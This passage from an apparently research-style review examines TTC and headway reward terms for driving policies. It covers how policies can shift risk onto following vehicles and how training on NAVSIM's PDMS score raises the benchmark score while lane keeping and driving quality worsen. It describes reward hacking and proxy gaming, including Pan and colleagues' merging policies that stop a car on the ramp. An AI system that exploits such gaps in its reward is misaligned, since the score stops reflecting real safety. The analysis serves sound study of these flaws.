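| Speed | 4.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

The comfortable mode kept more than twice the headway of the other mode at almost the same speed. Both modes used the same TTC weight, so the TTC term alone does not explain the difference. The headway bonus discourages long gaps as well as short ones, and the comfortable mode halves it. That mode also halves the speed reward and penalises jerk. Any of these changes could widen the following gap. Time spent crawling near traffic lights inflates both headway averages.

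Some designers add a term to prevent wide gaps. Li and Okhrin (2021), in *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, penalise a follower when it would need to brake harder than is comfortable to avoid a crash. Under this penalty alone, a follower could drop back any distance without losing reward. They therefore reward a gap near 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, and reduce that reward to zero as the gap approaches 4 metres plus 15 seconds. At 20 m/s, the best gap is 32 metres and the reward disappears at 304 metres. Li and Okhrin took this reward from earlier work. They did not train a policy without it, so they do not show that the follower would otherwise have dropped too far back.

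Other drivers are also more likely to move into a wide gap. Suppose a car follows at 25 m/s with a gap of 75 metres, or 3 seconds, and a five-metre car moves into the middle. The gap falls to 35 metres, or 1.4 seconds. To restore the 3-second gap, the policy has to slow down, and another driver may then move into the new gap. This is conjecture, because nobody could cut in during these experiments. The SUMO road has one lane in each direction, and Li and Okhrin train with only a leader and a follower.

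Policies can also drive too slowly without any surrogate term. In the overtaking task of Li and colleagues, another training method under the same plain cost ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 drives. It collided 97 times, while COX-Q collided 99 times and never ran out of time. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a policy trained with a sparse penalty that nearly stopped moving. Its collision rate was only 0.083, against 0.293 for a faster policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards, but its collision count per kilometre was extremely high because it covered so little distance. Slow driving after a TTC term is added is therefore weak evidence against the term unless the same policy drives faster without it.

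### Testing a policy on its own reward

When a designer trains a policy to keep TTC high, a high TTC in testing shows that the training worked, but not that the policy crashes less. The policy may have learned to raise TTC in ways that leave the danger unchanged, and a TTC test cannot detect this. For example, the car-following policy of Zhu and colleagues had fewer low TTC values than human drivers, but their reward penalised exactly those values.

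*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* also judges its policies partly by the TTC and headway in their reward. The comfortable mode has twice the headway but a slightly lower TTC, so which mode looks safer depends on the measure. In that mode, average TTC rose from 3.7 seconds in the lightest traffic to 6.4 seconds in the heaviest, which is hard to interpret as a gain in safety. The collision count is independent of these measures, but 25 drives without a crash could still occur with a true crash rate of about 11%.

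A change in reward can affect TTC and collisions differently. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains the surrounding traffic to endanger the ego vehicle by rewarding collisions, closeness and low TTC. Removing the TTC reward lowered the share of TTC values under 3 seconds from 10.0% to 7.1%, a clear drop of about three times the reported spread. The collision figure fell from 0.71 to 0.51, but its spread was about 0.25, so the effect on collisions is uncertain. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues found that a reward closer to the benchmark's formula raised the TTC score but slightly lowered the collision-avoidance score.

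The table groups the studies by whether they count collisions.

| Study | Collisions counted? | Does the comparison isolate the surrogate term? |
|---|---|---|
| *Balancing Progress and Safety* | Yes | Yes |
| *Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* | Yes | Yes |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan variant | Yes | No, the reward's form and the amount of training also changed |
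| *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* | Yes, none in 50 drives | No, every policy had a TTC term |
| Li and colleagues | Yes for the plain cost, no figures for TTC | Unclear, as they do not describe the trials in detail |
| Wu and colleagues | No, only edge contacts, exits and survival time | No, two other settings also changed |

TTC is still useful as a test measure when the reward leaves it out. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) refines a driving model with a reward for avoiding collisions and a distance term that draws it towards expert driving, and reports average TTC beside the success rate. Removing the collision reward clearly lowered TTC, and removing the distance term lowered it less. The model had no direct incentive to raise TTC, so the higher TTC with both terms is better evidence of a wider safety margin than it would be if TTC were rewarded.

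Collision counts are also incomplete if they cover only crashes involving the ego vehicle. A policy can lower that count and still cause a driver behind it to brake hard or hit someone else.

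## How can a policy keep its own measure high while other road users bear more risk?

Many TTC and headway terms cover only the gap ahead of the ego vehicle, so a policy can raise its score with a manoeuvre that makes a crash more likely for someone else (risk shifting). It can brake hard with a car close behind, cut in ahead of a faster vehicle, or rely on other drivers to brake or swerve until its own margin recovers. These incentives follow from the formulas. The experiments below measured how much some driving rules and policies burden other drivers, but none traced that burden to a TTC term.

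### Braking hard with a car close behind

Take again the car travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s. Its TTC is six seconds, and a penalty applies below seven. Now add a follower 15 metres behind, also at 25 m/s, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at a m/s², its TTC after t seconds is

front TTC = (30 − 5t + ½at²) / (5 − at)

Braking at 5 m/s² ends the penalty after 0.16 seconds, when the TTC rises above seven seconds, and matches the car's speed to the lorry's after one second. Braking at 1 m/s² takes 1.74 seconds to end the penalty and five seconds to match the speed. A front TTC term therefore favours the harder braking, although a steady 0.42 m/s² would be enough to avoid the lorry.

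The harder braking is worse for the follower. By the time its driver reacts, the gap has shrunk to 10 metres and the follower is closing at 5 m/s, so its TTC is 2 seconds. With the gentler braking, the gap is still 13.9 metres and the closing speed is 1.5 m/s, so its TTC is about 9 seconds.

An attentive following driver can cope with either, since the braking required is mild, at 1.25 m/s² behind the harder braking and about 0.6 m/s² behind the gentler. But a distracted driver who takes three seconds to react has to brake at 5 m/s² in the first case and only 1 m/s² in the second. The harder braking does have some benefit in front, because it leaves the ego vehicle 27.5 metres behind the lorry instead of 17.5.

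### What a jerk penalty changes

Most rewards also penalise jerk, which discourages sudden braking. The table applies the logarithmic TTC term and the jerk term of Zhu and colleagues to the example, at ten time steps per second and without discounting. The example uses only their formulas, because their policy cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². In the middle column, the car increases its braking in increments of 1 m/s², holds it at 5 m/s² and releases it in the same way.

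| | Sudden braking at 5 m/s² | Gradual build-up to 5 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to slow to 20 m/s | 1 s | 1.4 s | 5 s |
| Total TTC penalty | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.75 |
| Total jerk penalty | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 1.61 | 0.78 | 1.80 |
| Follower's TTC when its driver reacts | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |

The jerk penalty nearly cancels the advantage of sudden braking, but a policy can avoid most of that penalty by spreading the onset of braking over half a second. Its total penalty is then less than half that of gentle braking. This barely helps the driver behind, because the ego vehicle still slows by 5 m/s before that driver has reacted. A headway bonus would change the totals, since the manoeuvres leave the ego vehicle at different distances from the lorry.

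A jerk penalty accounts for the passengers' discomfort. The same jerk gets the same penalty whether the next car is 15 metres behind or the road is empty, so changing the penalty's weight cannot make it a measure of the follower's danger. The merging reward in Lin, McPhee and Azad (2022), *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split*, penalises jerk for passenger comfort and has a separate term for the braking of the vehicle behind.

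### Cutting in ahead of a faster vehicle

The ego vehicle could also avoid the lorry by changing lanes. Suppose the next lane is empty ahead, but a car is approaching in it at 33 m/s from 20 metres behind. After the lane change, the ego vehicle has no leader, so its front TTC is infinite and its penalty is zero. The car behind is closing at 8 m/s and has a TTC of 2.5 seconds. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car has 8 metres left and must brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a collision.

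A term based only on the front gap counts this lane change as an improvement. A term that uses the lowest TTC to any neighbour, as in *SceneFactory*, would also account for the approaching car. A collision penalty helps if the other car hits the ego vehicle, but such collisions may be rare in simulation. In the merging simulator of Lin and colleagues, vehicles on the main road normally brake at up to 4.5 m/s² but can reach 9 m/s² when the merging vehicle gets too close. A policy trained among such drivers can learn that cutting in seldom causes a crash, because the simulated drivers brake hard enough to avoid it.

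*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) measured this burden for a simple driving rule. A simulated car, whose cruise controller is designed never to hit the vehicle in front, merges onto a main road only if TTC and headway to the car behind exceed set thresholds. With low thresholds, the merging car made a car on the main road brake at 4 m/s² or harder in almost half of the drives. Higher thresholds reduced the hard braking, but the merging car gave way more often.

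Protecting the front gap was not enough to protect the traffic behind. However, the merging car cut in by following a hand-written rule, not a policy learned from a reward.

### Relying on others to give way

A policy can benefit from a conflict even when its safety measure penalises that conflict. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are both 40 metres from a merge point and travelling at 10 m/s, so they would collide in four seconds. If either car slows down, the conflict disappears and the TTC penalty ends, but the ego vehicle loses time only if it slows down itself. If the policy is also rewarded for progress, it therefore earns more by holding its speed when other drivers usually yield. The other driver might also swerve into the path of a third vehicle, and a term that covers only the ego vehicle's conflicts would still improve.

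In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) tested several controllers in 100 simulated merges, which gives some idea of how often a car can get through a merge at others' expense. They counted a drive as a success if nobody crashed and as a perfect success if no car lost any reward. In a drive without a crash, a car can lose reward only through hard or sudden braking.

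| Controller | Success | Perfect success | Average speed in perfect drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule | 80% | 12% | 17.0 m/s |
| Learned policy after the first training stage | 93% | 64% | 13.8 m/s |
| Learned policy after both stages | 100% | 95% | 17.5 m/s |

The car-following rule reacts only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. In 68 of the 100 merges, it avoided a crash but somebody had to brake hard. Hu and colleagues explain that a car driven by this rule relies on others to react to it.

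The first-stage policy is more relevant to reinforcement learning because it was trained. It had learned to yield to every car on the main road, which held up the vehicles behind it. In 29 merges, there was some hard braking but no crash. Caution towards traffic ahead can therefore also burden the vehicles behind. The reward had no TTC term, so these results do not show what such a term would add.

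### Rewards for merging that count other drivers' braking

Hu and colleagues penalise a car 5 points for making another car brake hard. A car earns 5 to 20 points for completing the merge, depending on how cooperative the simulated driver is meant to be. The joint reward also drops by 1 point each time a car brakes suddenly near the merge point, whoever caused it. The final policy did much better than the first-stage policy, but it had also trained among other learning cars and with a joint measure of success, so the improvement can't be credited to the braking penalty alone.

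Lin and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the follower's deceleration:

penalty per step = 0.015 × follower's deceleration / 4.5

At ten steps a second, the penalty for one second of braking at 4.5 m/s² is 0.15 points, compared with 1 point for a collision. The paper introduces the braking term to prevent congestion but says that it also contributes to safety. Another term rewards merging midway between two cars at the speed of the car in front. This target deliberately leaves out the follower's speed, because the follower's braking would otherwise encourage the merging car to brake as well and make the situation worse.

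The objective used by Arbabi and colleagues penalizes burdens on other drivers much more heavily. Completing a merge earns 5 points, making another driver brake at 4 m/s² or harder loses 5, and leaving the car behind with a TTC below 3.3 seconds or a headway below 1.3 seconds loses 10. A merge that forces one hard braking therefore earns nothing overall. They used this objective in a planner that searches possible futures while driving, not to train a policy. With enough search, the planner had no safety violations in 100 test drives and merged faster than the rule-based car.

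A reward can also give the headways ahead and behind equal weight, as Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) do for motorway driving in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*. This favours a position near the middle of a gap, but it also penalises the ego vehicle for being tailgated, even when it did nothing to cause this. The policy could reduce that penalty by speeding up or changing lanes, which may create a new danger. The paper reports front and rear risk as one figure, so its results do not show how the cars behind fared.

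### Adding the follower's TTC

*Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) extends the car-following reward of Zhu and colleagues to the vehicle behind. The policy receives the gap and speed difference to both its leader and its follower. The reward adds the follower's TTC and headway terms to those of the ego vehicle, with the same formulas and weights. The TTC penalty starts when TTC falls to 4 seconds.

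The policies were trained on a single-lane loop with ten vehicles, five of them automated. Tests also used a line of cars following a leader whose speed rose and fell, once with the headway bonus set to favour a short headway of 0.8 seconds. The safety score in that test is the logarithm of TTC divided by 4 seconds, so higher is better.

| | Front terms only | Front and rear terms, same training scheme | Front and rear terms, decentralised training |
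|---|---|---|---|
| Loop: mean TTC | 21.0 s | 22.4 s | 31.2 s |
| Loop: mean headway | 1.26 s | 1.73 s | 1.29 s |
| Varying speed, 0.8 s target: mean headway | 0.99 s | 1.01 s | 0.83 s |
| Varying speed, 0.8 s target: safety score | −1.66 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The best variant raised mean time-to-collision (TTC) on the loop by almost half, but its training scheme had changed too. With the same training scheme, the gain was only 1.4 seconds, and headway grew by more than a third. The longer headway could account for all of that gain. Mean TTC is also a poor measure of danger, because a few very long values can raise it while the short ones stay the same.

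The test with the short target headway is better evidence. The first two policies used the same training scheme and kept almost the same headway, but the one with rear terms had a much higher safety score. But with the usual target of 1.26 seconds, the policy with rear terms scored only slightly higher (0.67 against 0.59), and its jerk was nearly twice as high. It also had more information, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

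Shi and colleagues do not report the follower's TTC separately. In a line of automated cars, one car's rear TTC is the next car's front TTC, so some of the gain may come from cars no longer shifting risk to the car behind. To check this, they would have to measure TTC for the human-driven cars behind the automated ones.

### An emergency stop in a line of three

*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) examines the braking conflict in its most severe form. Three heavy vehicles follow one another at 18 to 22 m/s with gaps of only 5 to 10 metres. The first brakes as hard as it can, and the third does the same after 0.8 seconds. The middle one starts to respond after 0.5 seconds and can choose how hard to brake. The vehicles share their speeds, positions and braking ability with one another by radio.

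The reward for the middle vehicle includes TTC and distance penalties towards both neighbours, along with a penalty for the severity of any collision. In the tests, harm is the squared impact speed weighted by the vehicles' masses. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of braking in 10,000 random situations:

| Middle vehicle's braking | Situations with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
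| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking, from a formula | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy (SAC) combined with the formula | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned policy (PPO) combined with the formula | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Braking as hard as possible does the most to preserve the front gap, but it caused about six times the harm of the learned methods. The middle vehicle can brake at 7 m/s², while the one behind it can brake at only 6 m/s² and starts later. Longer initial gaps increased the average harm of hard braking, because the speed difference had more time to build before the rear vehicle hit the middle one. In one situation, a learned policy accelerated towards the vehicle ahead to gain room behind before braking fully.

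Reducing the risk of a front collision can therefore increase the risk of a rear one, at least with gaps this short. But full braking was a fixed rule in this study, which did not test a policy trained with a front-only TTC term. The learned methods also fell back on the formula whenever it predicted less harm, and their reward penalised collisions with either neighbour, so the contribution of the rear TTC term is unknown.

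### The missing experiment

To show that a TTC term shifts risk to other road users, a researcher would train the same policy with no TTC term, with a front-only term, and with terms for front and rear. They would then measure the TTC and deceleration of the vehicles behind, and count crashes between other vehicles. The simulated drivers behind would need realistic reaction times and occasional lapses of attention, because perfect drivers would hide the danger. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

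The nearest evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues show that a trained policy can burden others without crashing itself, and Wang and colleagues show that full braking for the vehicle ahead can increase total harm. Shi and colleagues come closest to testing the reward, but they do not report a separate result for the follower. A front-only TTC penalty could plausibly lead a policy to brake harder or cut in more often, but this is an inference from the formulas, and the effect could be anywhere from negligible to serious. Progress rewards, jerk penalties and collisions with the follower all discourage this behavior to some degree.

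### Crash records of cars struck from behind

When automated cars crash on public roads, they are often hit from behind. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers 168 crashes reported in California from 2014 to 2019, of which 62% were rear-end collisions. The automated car was stopped in 41% of all the crashes and slowing down in 10%. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that rear-end collisions made up 59% of crashes in autonomous mode and 40% in conventional mode.

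*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a newer comparison, from US federal reports for 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

A car that almost never hits anyone from behind would produce the same ratio even if others hit it no more often than they hit human drivers, so the ratio alone does not show that the car brakes abruptly. Jang compares the mix of crashes, not their rate. An analysis by Teoh and co-workers, which Jang cites, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars could therefore be struck from behind in a larger share of their crashes but less often per mile.

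Jang also considers whether abrupt braking could distort the ratio and finds no sign of it. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. This is only weak reassurance, because a car that is still moving when hit may be braking, and a stationary one may have stopped abruptly a second earlier.

Accounts of individual collisions can help show whether a car braked suddenly to protect its front gap. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 16 rear-end events, two of them simulated. In 15 of the 16, another vehicle struck the Waymo car. In one group of eight, the Waymo car was stopped at a traffic control in six and slowing gradually in two, so at least those eight do not fit the pattern of sudden braking.

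In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Zoox after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly in autonomous mode. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation, there were four crash reports and three injuries. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox told the regulator that its software might wrongly anticipate a collision when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind, and then brake too hard.

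In this case the software responded to the road user behind, but its response increased the danger, so tracking the follower is not enough if the car reacts in the wrong way. The case is not evidence about TTC rewards, because a hand-written prediction rule could produce the same fault as a learned policy. Crash reports generally do not show what reward, if any, shaped the driving. They also omit the many close calls in which the driver behind braked in time, which a follower's TTC would measure.

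### Is it the follower's fault?

One reply is that drivers are responsible for the gap they leave. In the lorry example, the follower drives 15 metres behind at 25 m/s, a headway of 0.6 seconds, and most people would blame that driver for a crash. The safe-distance rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise makes the rear car responsible for keeping enough room. On this view, the ego vehicle should keep a safe gap ahead and leave the follower to do the same.

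If a child steps into the road, a car should not brake less hard just because another driver is tailgating it. A policy that gave way to every tailgater would also reward aggressive driving. Arbabi and colleagues note that some drivers might become combative towards automated cars if the cars became known for always putting safety first.

But that reply doesn't apply when a car cuts in and takes away a gap the other driver had kept. Even a careful follower depends to some extent on how the car ahead brakes. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (Yimer, Wen and colleagues, 2020) modelled a human driver behind an automated car that stops suddenly, and found a two-second gap too short above 45 km/h. The model assumes the automated car can stop in almost no distance, which no real car can do by braking. If both cars braked equally hard, their braking distances would cancel and two seconds would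 cover the 1.5-second reaction time. The result is therefore too pessimistic for ordinary braking, but it shows how much the usual two-second rule relies on the car ahead needing some distance to stop.

Fault also does not determine who gets hurt. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) examines 2,273 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in which the striking driver was at fault. The struck vehicle had the higher share of injured occupants. A policy that provokes such crashes would therefore endanger its own passengers, regardless of who was found at fault. The study excludes motorcycles, whose riders are likely to be more vulnerable than the occupants of a car they hit.

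Although motorcyclists ran into the Zoox cars from behind, the company recalled the software on 258 vehicles. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2025) gave the reason that unexpected hard braking can increase the risk of a crash.

Deciding fault from crash reports is also difficult. Jang used a language model to classify reports written by the operating companies. The recorded contact areas identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators frame their accounts. A reward with an at-fault filter would need a more reliable rule, and even then it would give the policy no reason to avoid a crash that counts as the follower's fault. The TTC check in a widely used driving benchmark has a similar effect because it leaves out vehicles behind the ego vehicle.

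The argument that the follower would be at fault is strongest when the ego vehicle must choose between hitting something ahead and being hit from behind. It doesn't face that choice in the lorry example. Gentle braking avoids the lorry and gives the follower over four times the TTC that hard braking would, and the ego vehicle can lengthen the front gap a few seconds later. The policy's only loss from braking gently is a mild TTC penalty for about a second and a half, so the follower's fault doesn't justify braking harder.

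## What happens when time-to-collision is part of a benchmark score used as the training reward?

Some driving policies are now trained directly on a benchmark score that includes a TTC check. The main example is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) of NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving plans on recordings of real traffic. In published tests, training on PDMS raised the TTC part of the score slightly and the progress part by more. Some of these gains became losses when the simulator carried out the plans differently. The score also leaves out vehicles behind the car, so these results do not show how the training affects them.

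### How the score works

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark and its score. The policy receives sensor readings from one moment of a recorded drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller drives the car along that path in steps of 0.1 seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. Each scene then gets a score between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

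| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 1 if there is none, 0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for hitting a road user |
| DAC | Drivable-area compliance: the car stays on the road | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Ego progress: distance along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Time-to-collision stays above a threshold throughout | 0 or 1 |
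| C | Comfort: acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

A policy's benchmark result is its mean score over navtest, a set of about 12,000 test scenes. If the policy hits a road user or leaves the road, its score for that scene is zero, whatever the other terms are.

For the TTC term, the scorer projects the car forward at constant speed and heading from each step of the plan. According to *Centaur* (2025), a plan fails if any of these projections leads to a collision within one second. A single failure sets the term to zero for the whole scene, so a brief dip to 0.9 seconds lowers the score as much as a long period at 0.3 seconds.

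PDMS is a faster version of the score in nuPlan, the simulator that Jaeger and colleagues used. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), nuPlan's TTC rule always covers objects ahead and crossing traffic. It covers objects alongside only when the ego vehicle is changing lanes or is in an intersection, and it excludes vehicles behind.

### Why harm to a follower does not lower the score

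The collision term has a similar gap because of its at-fault filter, a rule that counts a collision only if the ego vehicle could be responsible. In nuPlan, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stopped road user, one ahead of it, or one in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. The rule excludes collisions in which the ego vehicle is hit from behind and any collision while the ego vehicle is stationary. NAVSIM also excludes rear-end collisions into the ego vehicle.

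The filter is justified because NAVSIM is a non-reactive simulation, in which a recorded car following the policy's car cannot brake in response to it. If the policy drives a little more slowly than the human did in the recording, the following car may drive through it. Counting this as a crash would penalise the policy for a collision that almost any real driver in the following car would have avoided.

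But the replay and the filter together hide both ways a follower could be harmed. In real traffic, a driver behind a car that brakes suddenly either brakes hard too or hits it. The replayed follower never brakes, so there is no hard braking to measure, and the filter discards the collision. In the earlier example of sudden braking behind a lorry, the replayed follower would hit the ego vehicle after 3.5 seconds, and PDMS would not change. nuPlan can also simulate vehicles that react, but its score has no term for how hard they brake.

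The filter covers some bad lane changes, because a collision with a car in the adjacent lane counts during the manoeuvre. But once the ego vehicle has settled in the new lane, a collision with a faster car that hits it from behind no longer counts.

*NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the car matters little in the benchmark. Consistent with this, a policy with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while two policies with cameras all round scored 83.4 and 84.0. ReCogDrive, a policy trained on PDMS, receives only a front camera image. It cannot detect a vehicle behind it, so even a reward that counted that vehicle's safety could only train it to brake gently whether or not one was there.

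PDMS gives a TTC of six seconds the full TTC score, so it doesn't encourage the policy to brake sharply for a distant vehicle, as longer-range TTC penalties do. But it also gives the policy little incentive to keep a generous gap.

### How much progress pays for a near miss

TTC and progress have the same weight, so a gain in one offsets an equal loss in the other. In scenes without a collision or road exit, a TTC failure lowers the score by 5/12, or about 0.42 points, while a progress gain of 0.05 raises it by 0.05 × 5/12, or about 0.021 points. If collisions, road keeping and comfort stay the same, a mean progress gain of 0.05 therefore offsets TTC failures in an additional 5% of these scenes.

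Within a single scene, extra progress almost never makes up for a TTC failure that is certain to happen, because the failure lowers the score as much as losing all progress. The tradeoff matters when the policy cannot predict what other road users will do. If driving faster raises progress by 0.05, it raises the expected score as long as the chance of a TTC failure rises by less than five percentage points.

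A similar calculation applies to collisions. If two plans pass every other test, the one with progress of 0.80 scores 0.917 and the one with 0.85 scores 0.938. The faster plan can hit another road user in up to 2.2% of scenes, or about one in 45, and still have the higher expected score. Few people would accept that trade on a real road, since each scene lasts only four seconds.

This arithmetic applies to each scene separately. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting a benchmark's average subscores into the PDMS formula, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

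Increasing TTC beyond one second doesn't raise the score. A four-second plan can end with the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, 11 metres behind a stopped car, and still get full marks with a TTC of 1.1 seconds. The vehicle would then have to brake at 4.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. Tailgating also passes if both vehicles are travelling at the same speed.

Human drivers pass the TTC test in every navtest scene because the NAVSIM team removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, and a TTC failure limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. The human drivers' progress averages 0.875, so a policy can beat their score by driving further in the same four seconds.

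### Training on the score

*NAVSIM* describes the weights as robust because the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their ranks when all weights were equal. This shows that the formula ranks finished policies consistently, but not how a policy would drive if it were trained on the formula.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, used PDMS as the reward for reinforcement learning. Their policy combines a vision-language model, which interprets the camera image, with a network that generates plans. It first learns to imitate human driving. In the reinforcement learning stage, it generates a group of plans for each scene, and the simulator scores them. Training then makes a plan more or less likely according to its advantage:

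advantage = (PDMS of the plan − group mean) / group standard deviation

An additional term keeps the policy close to what it learned by imitation. *FlowR2A* (2026) also builds its training reward from the NAVSIM score.

The table applies the formula to a made-up group of four plans that differ in progress. All four avoid collisions, stay on the road and pass the comfort test.

| Progress | PDMS if all pass TTC | Advantage | PDMS if the fastest fails TTC | Advantage |
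|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.917 | −1.34 | 0.917 | +0.53 |
| 0.82 | 0.925 | −0.45 | 0.925 | +0.58 |
| 0.84 | 0.933 | +0.45 | 0.933 | +0.63 |
| 0.86 | 0.942 | +1.34 | 0.525 | −1.73 |

When the fastest plan fails the TTC test, training strongly discourages it. When all four plans pass, they differ only in progress, so training favours the fastest even if its TTC fell to 1.1 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so the plans' advantages would be the same if they were 0.002 apart in progress instead of 0.02. Judging from the formula, training should therefore push the policy towards faster plans until some begin to fail the test, although the additional imitation term works against this.

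*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides earlier evidence that a more capable learner can exploit a flawed traffic reward that a weaker one does not. In its simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, the true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was for high average speed. Policies with small networks let the car they controlled merge, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, because merging slowed the more numerous cars on the motorway. This raised average speed but also average journey time, since the stopped car was stuck. The proxy was speed, so the experiment does not show that policies exploit TTC in the same way.

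### Does a higher score mean better driving?

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested whether PDMS gains reflect better driving. They are a different group from the Zhu teams behind the car-following reward and *SceneFactory*. They compared seven pairs of published policies, each before and after optimisation, without retraining any of them:

- Four pairs differ by reinforcement learning: ReCogDrive in two sizes (2B and 8B), Qwen-Drive and NoRD.
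- DiffusionDrive is an upgrade from an imitation-trained version to one trained by reinforcement learning.
- GTRS-Dense learns to predict the scores of candidate plans.
- TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for plans with a high predicted score while driving.

PDMS rose in all seven pairs, though TOAD's gain of 0.001 could be chance. Lane keeping, which PDMS does not count, got worse in six of the seven. Zhu and colleagues identify three blind spots that make such a mismatch possible.

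PDMS gives no weight to some behaviour, such as driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly equal in everything PDMS measures, but one plan in each pair drove against the traffic direction for 8.8 metres on average. The mean scores differed by only 0.00002.

A pass-or-fail term gives every passing plan the same score, even when the plans differ. Zhu and colleagues show this for comfort. Plans failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of evaluations, so the test rarely separated one plan from another. The upgraded DiffusionDrive chooses among 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates with different amounts of steering jitter tied for the highest score. The TTC term is also pass-or-fail, so it must also miss differences above its threshold.

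The simulated controller can also smooth a rough plan before the benchmark scores the motion. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car's motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Karnchanachari and colleagues require a controller in nuPlan partly to stop entrants from cheating with physically impossible plans. The controller does this, but it also hides how erratic a plan was.

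The table shows two of the pairs on navtest. Heading jitter is the sum of the changes in turning rate along the plan, so lower is better.

| | ReCogDrive-2B before | After | NoRD before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Heading jitter | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

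ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.042 points while three aspects of its driving got worse, but NoRD improved on all four measures with the same kind of reward. NoRD picks its plans from a fixed set based on human driving, which may prevent odd manoeuvres. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a possible explanation that nobody has tested. NoRD also started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve.

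NoRD's result also shows that a higher progress score does not always mean faster driving. Its progress score rose by 0.091 although its plans became slower and shorter. PDMS sets progress to zero in any scene where the vehicle collides with a road user or leaves the road, and the share of scenes with neither failure rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Average progress within those scenes hardly changed.

More intensive optimisation reduced driving-direction compliance, which PDMS omits. When TOAD's search ran without its safeguards, the plan with the highest predicted score gained 0.008 PDMS points within one round, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. The version that TOAD uses penalises uncomfortable plans and those far from the network's own proposals, and its direction compliance fell less.

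### Gains that became losses

In the standard NAVSIM test, the policy plans once per scene. Zhu and colleagues also let policies plan again every half second for four seconds, using images rendered from the car's new position. They compared two ways of carrying out the plans on 288 scenes from a set that had been difficult for another planner. In one, a controller steers a simulated car, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moves the car exactly as planned. Other road users repeated their recorded motion in both.

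| Policy | Execution | PDMS before → after training | TTC term before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | Controller | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | Playback | 0.688 → 0.452 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Controller | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Playback | 0.690 → 0.490 | 0.91 → 0.85 |
| Qwen-Drive | Controller | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.93 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | Playback | 0.787 → 0.398 | 0.96 → 0.74 |
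| NoRD | Controller | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| NoRD | Playback | 0.516 → 0.672 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

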